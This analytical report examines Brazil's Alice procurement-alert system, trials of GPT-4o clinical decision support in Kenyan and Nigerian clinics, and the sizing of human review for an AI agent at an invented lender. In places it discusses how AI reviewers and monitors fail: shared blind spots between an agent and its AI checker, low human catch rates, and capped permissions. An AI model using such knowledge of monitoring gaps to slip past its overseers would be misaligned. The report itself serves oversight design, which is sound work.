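The CGU aims to finish within eight days of publication, so the hospital can correct the notice before bidding starts. According to the OECD's *Robot Alice*, an entry in a database of government innovations, traditional audits take more than 400 days on average. By then the hospital might already have paid for the scanners.

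### Two institutions and a period of disuse

In 2016, the CGU shared Alice with the Federal Court of Accounts (TCU), which audits the government from outside and supports Congress. The TCU has since developed its own version. Menezes (2021), in *Inteligência artificial para identificação de indícios de fraude e corrupção*, describes nine text tests on tender notices and 23 database tests on online auction records. The database tests look for bidders who share an accountant, address or telephone number, which may be a sign that one group is posing as several competitors.

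While the TCU was developing its version, the CGU's auditors stopped using theirs. During the first tests in 2014, critics worried that Alice would draw attention away from tenders with other problems, and that compulsory audits left no time for its alerts. The CGU made Alice available to all its auditors in 2015 but let each department decide whether to use it, and by 2018 it had fallen into disuse.

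Rocha and colleagues say the technology was adequate but the CGU had no standard procedure that every department had to follow. Borges and colleagues also blame technical limitations. The CGU adopted some of the TCU's improvements and connected Alice to its audit software, so that serious alerts became tasks someone had to complete. *Elevating public eProcurement* (2023), a study of both institutions, lists fit with auditors' daily work among 14 factors in Alice's implementation.

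### How many purchases reach an auditor

In 2023 Alice analysed 190,923 purchases and the CGU began 203 audits as a result, about one for every 940 purchases. The ratio understates the auditors' coverage, because Alice also analyses tenders from states, cities and courts that the CGU doesn't audit.

Jornal Panorama Minas, a regional news site, reports that only 19,904 of the 118,069 purchases in 2024 came from bodies under the CGU's supervision. The CGU began 206 audits, about one for every 97 purchases by those bodies.

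| Year | Purchases analysed | From bodies the CGU audits | Preventive audits | Value of audited purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Not given | Not given | 41 | R$4.2 billion |
| 2020 | Not given | Not given | 77 | R$2.69 billion |
| 2023 | 190,923 | Not given | 203 | R$27 billion |
| 2024 | 118,069 | 19,904 | 206 | R$25.57 billion |

The R$27 billion for 2023 (about $5 billion) is the total price of the purchases that auditors examined, including any in which they found nothing wrong. If an auditor finds that a R$100 million tender is 5% too expensive, the government saves R$5 million. In 2024, the CGU's completed audits saved R$257 million, about 1% of the value of all purchases under audit that year. That share may rise as the CGU finishes the remaining audits.

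Agencies suspended or cancelled R$9.7 billion of purchases between 2019 and June 2022 after Alice's alerts. This total may overstate savings, because an agency that suspends a tender may correct it and buy the same goods a month later. The OECD entry reports financial benefits of R$1.3 billion for 2019 to 2022, calculated by the CGU's own method.

### Who sets the limit

The UK's Frontier Tech Hub tests new technologies for international development. Its *What happens when the algorithm marks its own homework?* says that Alice's most important design choice was to flag only as many cases as auditors can act on, and that the team made this choice deliberately and wrote it down. *Lessons from the frontier of AI in international development*, published by the UK's foreign ministry (FCDO), repeats the claim. Neither names the document in which the team recorded the choice.

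The reasoning is sound, because auditors who receive too many weak alerts may stop reading them. But the CGU's own figures don't match the description, because Alice produced far more alerts than auditors were recorded as analysing. In 2021 it checked 35,461 purchases from bodies that the CGU audits and produced 4,528 alerts. The audit software recorded auditors analysing 646 of them, or 14%.

The description fits the later step better, when Alice selects which alerts become audits. Rocha and colleagues say that this selection depends on preset criteria for value, seriousness and importance, but they don't say that the CGU based those criteria on its auditors' available hours. It may have done so. The number of audits barely changed between 2023 and 2024, although Alice analysed 38% fewer purchases, which could be explained by a fixed number of available auditors or by a steady supply of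 very large purchases above the value limit.

Dantas and Martins (2022), in *Estudo sobre a eficácia e a eficiência do uso da ferramenta Alice*, say that one person generally analyses an alert within seven working days. At seven days each and 220 working days a year, the 646 recorded analyses would have kept about 21 auditors busy full time for a year, and all 4,528 alerts about 144. Borges and colleagues put the CGU's audit staff at about 1,157. The CGU could probably have checked every alert by giving up much of its other work, so how many alerts it can check depends partly on its priorities.

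TCU's *ALICE 360 V2* (2025), a set of slides about a newer version of ALICE, is the closest thing to a written rule. The newer version lets each organisation choose the smallest purchase it wants analysed. With a limit of R$10,000, ALICE finds more problems but creates more alerts, so the slides suggest R$1 million for small teams that need a manageable workload. They don't explain how a team should calculate its own limit.

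An office could set a minimum value for the alerts it checks, based on how many its staff can handle. For example, if three auditors each spend 110 days a year on alerts and an alert takes five days, they can check 66 a year. The office could rank last year's alerts from highest to lowest value and use the value of the 66th as this year's minimum. It would have to repeat the calculation whenever it added a test or lost an auditor.

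It could also reduce the number of alerts by switching off unreliable tests, as the CGU does, or send the alerts to more people. Alice's emails now reach more than 900 users in 312 organisations, including internal auditors at some of the buying agencies. This brings in people who know the purchase, but it could also warn a dishonest official that someone has spotted the wording of the notice.

### What lies below the limit

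A limit based on staff time reflects how many alerts an office can handle, not how many tenders have problems. In 2021, 3,882 of the alerts had no recorded analysis. If about a quarter of them were correct, as in the small sample that Dantas and Martins studied, auditors left more than 900 real problems without a recorded check. This is a rough guess, because the skipped alerts may have been weaker, and Rocha and colleagues note that managers may have fixed some problems after an informal call.

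Another 30,933 purchases produced no alert. Rocha and colleagues see an advantage in Alice evaluating every transaction rather than a sample. But it can check only for problems that someone has written a test for. If an official phones a favoured supplier to reveal the other bids, the tender documents will not show it.

None of the CGU's descriptions of Alice mentions auditors checking a random sample of tenders without alerts. Before launch, the CGU built a test collection of 140,888 tenders, measured how often each type of alert was right, and set aside the worst-performing tests. This evaluation measured false alarms but would not have shown how many irregular tenders Alice missed. The CGU had experience with random selection from an audit programme that chose municipalities by lottery, but that programme didn't test what Alice missed in federal tenders.

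Small purchases also get less attention when the limit is based on value. The 203 audits in 2023 covered purchases worth an average of R$133 million each. An overpriced R$50,000 order of medicine would be trivial by comparison, but it could leave a remote clinic short for months. Suppliers who guess the limit can also split a contract into pieces below it. Dantas and Martins say the CGU keeps its tests confidential because publishing them would help people evade them.

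Random checks don't depend on secrecy in this way, because suppliers can't predict which tenders auditors will choose. Even a few dozen checks a year, including some on small purchases, would give the CGU a first estimate of what Alice misses.

### What the evaluations measured

Menezes studied the TCU's version from 2017 to 2020 and credits it with protecting R$291 million that the government might otherwise have spent improperly. She found few cases in which the TCU held officials responsible for fraud or corruption.

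Menezes used 28 entries from the TCU's annual reports, some covering several tenders, and then searched the TCU's website for proceedings against the officials who had signed the documents. The TCU may have chosen to report these tenders because they were successes. Some of the money might also have been safe without Alice, for example if a losing bidder had complained. Menezes wanted to interview staff about how they used the system, but after six months the TCU had not authorised the interviews.

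The total also depends heavily on what one counts. Rocha and colleagues cite a TCU figure of R$3.8 billion in benefits from Alice in 2019 alone, 13 times Menezes's total for four years.

The alerts may have worked even though few officials were held responsible. Menezes explains that an early warning lets an agency correct or cancel a tender before spending the money, which also tends to keep officials out of proceedings. Her search would also have missed criminal cases and disciplinary action elsewhere. But if nobody investigates why a notice favoured one supplier, the official who wrote it can try again with different wording.

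In a study of false alerts at the CGU, Dantas and Martins examined 17 alerts from 2021 about three state-owned technology and telecommunications companies. Auditors had rejected 13 of the alerts (76%). The researchers chose these companies because the data were easy to obtain and they had little time. Even if the 17 alerts had been a random sample, the true share of correct alerts could be anywhere between about 7% and 50%.

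Alice may also perform better elsewhere than this sample suggests. State-owned companies follow a different procurement law from ordinary agencies, and Dantas and Martins say the tests need adapting to it. The data also have small problems. One tender appears twice among the false alerts, and auditors were still examining one of the four alerts listed as correct.

The few correct alerts still paid for the work. Auditors recorded R$18.4 million in benefits, including R$16.5 million from one data centre tender. Dantas and Martins equate the total to about 60 years of one auditor's salary. Checking the 13 false alerts would have taken at most 91 working days, less than half a year for one person. A high rate of false alerts can therefore be affordable when a correct one is worth millions. The greater danger may be that auditors who reject three out of four alerts start rejecting correct ones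 out of habit, which Dantas and Martins did not test.

In *Mapeamento de processos (BPM) para prevenção de fraudes em compras públicas*, Leão (2025) followed one alert after it reached the Federal University of Amazonas. The CGU wrote a report, which passed through the rector's office, the document registry, the executive directorate, internal audit and the administration department before reaching the tender committee. Most offices only recorded the report and forwarded it, and none could give it priority. The process ran from May to July 2025.

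This undergraduate study examined a single case using only documents, so it can't show how other agencies respond. But it does show how an agency can lose the time saved by an eight-day audit. Leão suggests telling the tender committee immediately and pausing the tender until the CGU reports. That would prevent the university from signing a bad contract, but if most alerts are false, it would also delay many legitimate purchases. The university could limit automatic pauses to alerts from tests that are usually right.

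### Alice 360

The TCU's newer version, Alice 360, is closer to an AI agent than the original. Until 2023 it relied on fixed rules and on categories that people maintained. The current version uses several agents based on language models. The first sorts each item into a category and decides which features affect its price. A second compares the item with similar ones to look for price differences. A third reviews the categories every week and proposes changes, which a person must approve.

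*ALICE360*, by Mendonça, Ramos and colleagues, describes how Alice 360 judges a price. The system searches past purchases for similar descriptions, and a language model removes the ones that aren't comparable. The system then chooses a statistical method to decide whether the price is unusual. If it finds fewer than three comparable items, it returns "inconclusive".

One method uses the interquartile range, the difference between the prices a quarter and three-quarters of the way up the list. Suppose those prices for a laptop are R$4,700 and R$5,300. The range is R$600, and the usual upper limit is the higher price plus 1.5 times the range, or R$6,200. A tender at R$7,000 would trigger an alert.

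The calculation is reliable only if the purchases being compared are similar. If the tender includes a five-year warranty and the earlier purchases didn't, R$7,000 may be reasonable. If the model mistakenly includes powerful workstations in the comparison, the limit rises and an overpriced laptop passes. According to the slides, the pilot compared items using only the purchasing portal's summary data, which may leave out details such as the warranty.

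The pilot involved two TCU audit departments and six state or municipal audit courts.

| Reported result | Who measured it | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Four investigations in three hours, up from one | One TCU audit department | Whether the faster investigations were as thorough |
| 94.1% precision and 96.7% accuracy | Audit teams in the pilot | How many prices were really too high, since the teams checked only whether the system found similar items |
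| 70–75% success rate | TCU | What counts as a success, since the slides give the same figure for reading documents |
| Overpricing confirmed by inspections | Mato Grosso do Sul's audit court | How many cases it confirmed |

The inspections are the most convincing evidence because someone checked an alert against evidence from outside the system. All the measurements come from the TCU or its partners, and Mendonça and colleagues describe theirs as preliminary and based on a limited sample. They plan to measure false alerts and recall (the share of real problems that the system finds) next.

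In its slides, the TCU calls the 70–75% success rate the best balance between cost and value, arguing that greater precision would cost far more for little benefit. That may be right, but the TCU can't know without estimating the cost of an overpriced purchase that the system misses, and the slides give no such estimate.

Alice 360 requires auditors to open the earlier purchases and decide whether they are really comparable, whereas with the original text tests they could find the suspicious phrase and see whether it broke a rule. They can do this because the system lists its sources and explains why it accepted or rejected each item. But a clearer display didn't help users of the web agent Magentic-UI catch more errors, so the TCU should test whether auditors notice a bad comparison.

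The pilot organisations share about 50 categories, so the person who approves a category change has more influence than someone who checks a single alert. If a category for medicines ignores the dose, every organisation that uses it may compare 10-milligram tablets with 50-milligram ones. The TCU also presents the agents' checks on one another as a safeguard, though these checks would be weaker if the agents shared a model.

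In November 2025 the TCU was still collecting users' comments informally and developing a form for rating the analyses. The form would help record false alerts, but to measure recall, auditors would also have to examine items the system had passed as normal.

### Auditors whom most offices don't have

Alice had unusually capable users. The CGU's auditors wrote the first version themselves, initially on their own computers. When the purchasing portal's security puzzles blocked automatic downloads, one auditor personally paid for a service that had people solve them, until the team wrote software to do it.

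The auditors also don't work for the agency whose tender they are checking. The TCU is outside the executive branch, and the CGU, though part of it, is separate from the hospitals and universities doing the buying. Even with these advantages, the CGU stopped using Alice for a time and recorded no analysis for most of the 2021 alerts.

In a small municipality, the clerk who receives an alert may have written the notice herself. She may not know whether a data centre needs a particular cooling system, and her mayor may be a friend of the supplier. Raising the value limit would give her fewer alerts to read, but it wouldn't give her the knowledge to judge them or the independence to act. The municipality would need to send its alerts to an outside body, such as a regional audit court, with enough auditors to read them.

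## AI as a second reader in Kenyan and Nigerian clinics

Alice checks the work of Brazilian officials, but an auditor still has to confirm each alert. Some clinics in Kenya and Nigeria have tried a simpler arrangement, in which an AI system checks a health worker's decision and sends any warning straight back to that worker. Because the second reader is software, it can check every case.

Clinics with few senior doctors are a strong test of this idea, because an AI reader should help most where there is no human reader. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in OECD countries. Clinical officers provide much of Kenya's primary care. They study for three years, work under supervision for another, and then often have no senior colleague to consult. Researchers can also check results in a clinic in ways they can't in a benefits office. A second doctor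 can examine the same patient, a laboratory can test a diagnosis, and someone can phone the patient two weeks later.

In a Rwandan study (*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*), AI models scored 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than local clinicians on written cases, using a five-point scale. But a written case already contains the facts that a clinician would have to get from the patient.

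### How AI Consult works

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, which see more than 1,000 patients a day in total. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes Penda's checking tool, AI Consult. A clinical officer types notes into an electronic record. Each time she leaves a main field (complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines), the software sends what she has written so far to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average within three seconds.

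| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician must do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | Nothing, but she can click a bell to read the advice |
| Red | Possible danger to the patient | Read and acknowledge a pop-up before continuing |

Even at red, she can leave her decision unchanged.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case in which Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. A yellow alert from the AI tool prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

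Penda first considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. The team also had to limit the number of alerts, as with Brazil's procurement alerts. Missing vital signs trigger a red alert, but Penda made the rule for incomplete medical histories more lenient.

### The earlier version

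The first version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations and found harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). Some mistakes came from a lack of local knowledge. For example, the model called a blood oxygen level of 95% abnormal, although it is normal at Nairobi's altitude.

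Clinicians at least partly adopted 58% of the harmful recommendations but only 22% of the beneficial ones. Part of the difference may come from how much work each kind of advice required. When the researchers audited the 37 most serious cases, they found that many were judgement calls and that most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment already in the notes. A clinician counts as adopting that advice if she changes nothing, whereas beneficial advice usually requires a change.

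### The 2025 study of nearly 40,000 visits

Penda introduced the automatic version in January 2025. At each of 15 clinics, it gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians and compared the two groups until 18 April. OpenAI paid for the study and helped analyse it.

To judge errors, 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. They did not know about the tool. They rated the medical history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

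| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction from March |
|---|---|---|
| Medical history | 17% | 32% |
| Tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

In the first month, diagnosis and treatment errors fell so little that the change could be due to chance. From March, the tool prevented one treatment error for about every 14 visits. Together with the 13% reduction, this implies that clinicians made treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, a worthwhile improvement that still leaves many errors.

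These rates are uncertain because pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly more often than chance would predict. A bigger problem is that the physicians judged care from the notes. By the end of the study, the median note was 600 characters long in the group with the tool and 490 in the other group. If the tool reminded a clinician to write down advice she would have given anyway, the physicians would have rated her care higher even though the patient received the same care.

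Korom and colleagues also had two AI models grade the notes. The models' grades showed 19% and 22% reductions in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' grades. Korom and colleagues suggest the models' figures may be higher because an AI model had also assessed the notes as the clinicians wrote them.

### What managers changed

The tool also ran for clinicians who couldn't see its alerts, so Penda could compare how often visits ended with a red alert unresolved with and without access to the alerts. At first the rate was 35–40% in both groups. The alerts were generally good, but clinicians who had access to them often didn't see them or act on them.

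Penda's managers then began to promote the tool. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others, and managers told each clinician their rate of unresolved red alerts and how they ranked. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% in the silent group. The share of visits in which clinicians with the tool received a red alert on their first attempt also fell, from 45% to 35%. They may have learned to avoid common mistakes, or to write notes that don't trigger red alerts.

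It's impossible to say how much of this came from management, because Penda had also made the tool faster and more reliable. In the first month, an infant with low oxygen died after several red alerts had recommended oxygen. The clinician may not have seen them, because the pop-ups did not always appear.

Responding to alerts also took time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13 without. If that difference held across 1,000 visits a day, it would add about 57 hours of staff time a day. But in a later trial at the same clinics, the median was 11 minutes in both groups, so the added time may be much smaller.

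### The randomised trial

The 2025 study reached only about 39% of patients for follow-up. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, ran a trial designed around patient outcomes. Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 facilities. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with the tool (52) or without it (51). Research assistants phoned patients after 3 and 14 days. The trial counted a treatment as failed if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level or suffered a safety event, such as a missed diagnosis or death. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the cases without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

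Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). But after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The data are therefore consistent with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase, or between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

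The adjustment reverses the direction of the result because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If some clinics treat sicker patients, the raw rates are misleading, so it was right to adjust. But the evidence of a benefit is weak, because the benefit appears only after adjustment and could still be due to chance.

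The tool clearly improved the written record. When physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher with the tool for each of diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness. But the trial found no improvement in several specific decisions, including whether clinicians used antibiotics correctly or diagnosed high blood pressure.

Independent reviewers attributed none of the trial's 27 hospitalisations and six deaths to the tool, but a trial of this size could have missed rare harms. Even with no harm among 4,693 patients, the true rate could be as high as one in about 1,600, or roughly 250 patients a year across Penda's 400,000 annual visits.

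The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The physicians thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 28% of cases. The bigger weakness was therefore in how clinicians responded to the alerts.

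### How better decisions can leave outcomes unchanged

Many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, as Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. A cold, for example, goes away even if the clinician makes a prescribing error.

If the tool prevents 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits, as the 2025 figures imply, and one error in 50 leads to treatment failure within two weeks, it would prevent between one and two failures per 1,000 patients. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a fall from 20 failures per 1,000 to 10. Bilal Mateen, another of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients.

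Two weeks is also too short to see some benefits, such as a stroke avoided by treating high blood pressure. Patients may return for reasons that have little to do with the quality of their care. In the 2025 study, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medicines sought care outside Penda, compared with 7.9% of those who received inappropriate ones. A clinician who rightly refuses an antibiotic may therefore have more dissatisfied patients, and those who come back with the same symptoms could count as treatment failures.

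Or the tool may have improved the notes more than the care. The Kenyan studies can't rule this out, because most of their evidence of better decisions comes from the notes.

### Two clinics in Nigeria

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, looked for evidence outside the notes. They worked with 21 community health extension workers at two private clinics in the city of Kano. Such workers have a three-year diploma and are often the main providers in understaffed public clinics.

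A health worker saw each patient, wrote a care plan, received comments from a language model and revised the plan. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated the original and revised plans without being told which was which. The study covered 660 patients, but a software error kept the plans in the same order during the first weeks, so the ratings come from a later group of 491. The researchers also offered tests for malaria, urinary infections and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms.

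In 95% of cases, the health workers said the comments helped them provide better care, and they changed 54% of prescriptions. But the physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the revisions reduced this by only about one percentage point, which could easily be chance. Slightly fewer plans left out a medicine or care instructions, while unhelpful tests rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

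The laboratory results were mixed too. The comments led health workers to drop 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. Health workers also added 27 anaemia tests and 15 urinary infection tests, but only one of each was positive. The share of patients who would have received the wrong treatment for these conditions did not change significantly.

Academic physicians who read the notes judged the revised plans much more favourably. In 59 cases chosen for their high or changed harm ratings, they found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the share was about 16 percentage points lower for the revised ones. The physicians who had met these patients saw no significant improvement. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with high blood pressure. The academics may have better understood the long-term risks, or the treating physicians may have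 known that a patient would probably not follow more aggressive treatment.

The model made about 3.8 suggestions per patient, and 53% of them would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's. Health workers adopted 37% of these suggestions and 34% of those that would have moved the plan further away, so they were barely able to tell useful advice from the rest. Judging suggestions this way assumes the physician's plan is correct, which it won't always be. Another AI model also classified the suggestions.

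The Kenyan and Nigerian studies agree more than their headlines suggest.

| Study | People who read the notes | Evidence from outside the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya, 2025 | Fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment | No significant difference in how many patients still felt unwell |
| Kenya, trial | Better diagnoses, plans and records | No significant difference in treatment failure |
| Nigeria | Fewer errors in 59 selected cases | Little or no improvement according to treating physicians, and mixed laboratory results |

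In all three studies, the tool looks better on paper than by other measures. The studies differ in ways that could matter, though. The Nigerian health workers knew that a physician would treat the patient. They also rotated through the study, seeing 25 to 40 patients each, so they had less practice with the tool than Penda's clinicians. Both Kenyan studies used GPT-4o. A newer model might give better advice, but health workers would still have to recognise which advice to follow.

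### The comparison with existing care

Supporters of medical AI often argue that it should be compared with the care people get now. Vota (2025) takes this argument furthest in *When Does NOT Using AI in LMIC Healthcare Become Unethical?*, writing that withholding generative AI from health systems in poorer countries will soon be as indefensible as denying any other life-saving treatment. Eleni Linos, who directs Stanford's Center for Digital Health, speaks more mildly of a "tension between the perfect and good" in Stanford University's *Gen AI’s potential to transform global medical care* (2025).

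AI Consult should be judged against the care patients in Nairobi get now, because they don't have the option of a senior doctor who reads every note. If more than half of visits contain a treatment error, a second reader can miss many errors and still be useful. Waiting for a perfect tool would leave today's errors in place. The Kenyan trial used this standard by comparing the tool with Penda's usual care.

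By that standard, however, the evidence doesn't support Vota's conclusion. Neither Kenyan study showed a significant benefit to patients, let alone lives saved. Vota's argument relies on AI systems diagnosing more accurately than doctors, but accurate advice does little if health workers can't tell when to follow it.

The AI tools should also be compared with other ways of improving care. Before adopting AI Consult, Penda added simple reminders to its electronic records and made other quality improvements, and compliance with guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year. Abaluck and colleagues cite a large randomised trial in Nigeria in which adding one physician to a public clinic improved both care and patients' outcomes. That evidence is stronger than any for the AI tools, although a physician costs far more.

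Low cost is the best argument for the tool. At four cents a patient, using the model for all 400,000 of Penda's annual visits would cost about $16,000, not counting surrounding software or coaching time. In the trial, patients in the tool group also spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics. A clinic like Penda can reasonably use something this cheap and apparently safe while researchers look for a benefit to patients, though it would be much less reasonable for a health ministry to hire fewer doctors because of it.

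### Limits for overseeing AI agents

AI Consult only gave advice. A wrong alert might waste a minute or mislead a clinician, but the tool couldn't prescribe medicine. The trial's safety findings don't cover an office that lets an AI reviewer block or release payments by itself, because there a mistake takes effect without anyone having to agree.

An AI second reader also doesn't reduce the workload as an agent might, because the clinician still sees the patient, writes the notes and makes the decision. If an office wants an agent because it has too few staff, a second reader would lead to more careful decisions, but staff would still have to decide every case.

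The tool also depends on good records. Penda had an electronic record system, reliable supplies and laboratories that could carry out the tests the tool suggested. A clinic with only paper files would have nothing for the tool to read. Even at Penda, several safety reports involved details that the clinician had never entered. Engineering can remove some limits, such as the need for a constant internet connection. *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* describes a system that works without one in four rural Kenyan facilities, where experts rated 75% of its recommendations correct and another 15% partly correct. Staff still need to take measurements such as the baby's temperature.

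The results apply least well when the first decision also comes from an AI. A clinician and a language model tend to make different mistakes. For example, a clinician may forget to check a heart rate at the end of a long shift, while a model may fail to account for Nairobi's altitude. Two AI systems, such as an agent that makes payments and another that approves them, are more likely to make the same mistake.

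Suppose an agent makes ten errors and a reviewer normally catches 80% of errors. If their mistakes are unrelated, two errors remain. If the reviewer shares the misunderstanding that caused five of the errors, it misses those five and one of the others, so six remain. An office could test an AI reviewer with planted errors, as it would a human one, using the kinds of error its agent has made before. It could also give the reviewer evidence that the agent didn't use, just as a malaria test result can contradict both a clinician and a language model.

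## Fitting an oversight plan to the available staff

An AI reviewer can read everything an agent does, but people still have to act on its warnings and test whether it is reliable. An institution can work out beforehand how much checking its staff have time for. The example below is an invented small public lender with assumed figures.

The lender's agent takes 2,000 actions a day. It sends 1,200 payment reminders and receipts, makes 600 changes to loan records, and issues 200 loan payouts and refusals. Two reviewers each have four hours a day left for review after phone calls and other duties.

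### What eight hours of review can catch

At three minutes a check, reviewing all 2,000 daily actions would take 100 hours, or 25 reviewers working four hours each. The two reviewers have eight hours a day between them, enough to check 160 actions (8%). Lighter reporting rules for small lenders might free an hour or two, but full review would need another 92.

Suppose 2% of the actions are wrong, which is 40 a day, and each reviewer spots 70% of the errors she sees. If the reviewers pick 160 actions at random, they will see about three errors and spot about two.

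Reviewers can catch more errors by choosing which actions to check. Suppose payouts and refusals make up the riskiest tenth of the actions and contain half of the errors, so that one in ten of these actions is wrong. If the reviewers spend all 160 checks on them, they will review 16 wrong actions and spot about 11 of the errors. The other 29 errors will still get through.

The 70% catch rate may be optimistic. Participants judging the web agent Magentic-UI caught just over half of its wrong answers, and Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. At the testers' rate, reviewers would catch about two errors a day even in the riskiest tenth. The lender can measure its own reviewers' catch rate by planting known errors.

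The three minutes per check cover only the reading. If each error takes another 15 minutes to correct, the reviewers have time for about 118 checks a day in the riskiest tenth and will catch about eight errors.

### Finding the riskiest tenth

A real lender may not know which tenth is riskiest. It needs a record of past errors to find out, and a new lender has none. Complaints are a poor substitute because people who gain from an error rarely report it.

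The lender could start with a month of random checks. In 20 working days, the reviewers would check 3,200 actions and find about 45 errors. About half would be in payouts and refusals, so the lender would learn that these deserve more attention. But the risk may depend on a combination of details, such as first-time borrowers in one district whose names have two spellings. If the 45 errors were spread over dozens of combinations, most combinations would have one error or none.

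A lender could instead check the largest payments, much as an office could set a minimum value for alerts from Brazil's Alice. This makes sense if the aim is to limit losses. But if only 0.5% of large payments are wrong, 160 checks would catch about one error every two days, which is fewer than the same number of random checks would catch.

Some checks should stay random even after the lender knows where most errors are. If reviewers look only at payouts and refusals, nobody will notice when the agent starts damaging loan records. Suppose they use 40 of their 160 checks on actions drawn at random from all 2,000. They will catch about nine errors a day instead of 11, but they will have an estimate of the overall error rate and some chance of noticing a new fault.

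### What a random sample can reveal

If a share *p* of actions is wrong, the chance that one randomly chosen action is right is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* of them are all right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that the sample contains at least one error is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 2% of the agent's outputs contain errors, a random sample of 40 has a 55% chance of including at least one error. On average the sample contains less than one of the day's 40 errors, so it is almost useless for catching individual errors.

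Now suppose an update makes the agent misread dates, and 20% of its actions go wrong. A sample of 40 will contain eight errors on average, and the chance that it contains none is about one in 7,500. A sample this small will almost certainly include errors from a widespread fault, even though it misses nearly all isolated errors.

Reviewers will find an error on many ordinary days, so a single error doesn't prove there is a new fault. The lender could stop the agent whenever reviewers find three in the random sample. With reviewers who spot 70% of errors, this rule would catch the date fault on its first day 93% of the time. It would cause a false alarm about once every 11 weeks. The reviewers should spread the 40 checks over the day, since a fault that starts at nine could otherwise run until they start checking at four.

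The rule won't catch a fault in a rare type of action. If the agent makes ten write-offs a day and gets them all wrong, the overall error rate rises by only half a percentage point.

If the lender checks a random sample of *n* actions and finds no errors, it can also be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. A true error rate of *p* would give a clean sample with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which equals 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 160 clean random checks, the limit is 1.9%, which still allows up to 37 wrong actions a day.

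Reviewers who miss errors weaken both results. If they spot 70%, the error rate they can see is 0.7*p*, so the limit becomes 3/(0.7*n*).

| | Reviewers who spot every error | Reviewers who spot 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding an error in 40 checks if 2% are wrong | 55% | 43% |
| The same if 20% are wrong | Over 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Upper limit on the error rate after 160 clean checks | 1.9% | 2.7% |
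| Clean checks needed to show a rate below 1% | 300 | About 430 |

A tired reviewer who approves everything will report no errors in the sample, so the formula's result is reliable only if the lender puts in an accurate detection rate. The limit also applies only to the period the reviewers sampled, so they have to start counting again after an update to the agent.

### Changing what the agent may do

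Choosing checks well can't close a gap between eight hours and 100, so the lender also has to change the agent's job.

The institution can first narrow the agent's permissions. Ordinary software can send reminders and receipts from fixed templates, and staff can test each template once instead of reading 1,200 messages a day. That leaves the agent with 800 actions a day.

The lender can then treat actions differently depending on whether it can undo them. If the loan register keeps old entries, staff can reverse a wrong change, so 40 random checks a day may be enough. Payouts and refusals are harder to undo, so the agent should hold them until a reviewer approves them. But reviewing all 200 would take ten hours, on top of two hours for the random checks.

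The lender therefore also needs a cap. Suppose the agent may prepare at most 100 payouts and refusals a day, and loan officers handle the rest as they did before.

| Plan | Agent's actions a day | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve every action | 2,000 | 100 hours |
| Software sends reminders and receipts | 800 | 40 hours |
| Reviewers approve payouts and refusals, and sample 40 record changes | 800 | 12 hours |
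| The agent prepares at most 100 payouts and refusals | 700 | 7 hours |

The last plan leaves an hour for sending rejected cases back to loan officers and for planting test errors. Automatically reconciling payouts with the bank statement would add little work on a normal day.

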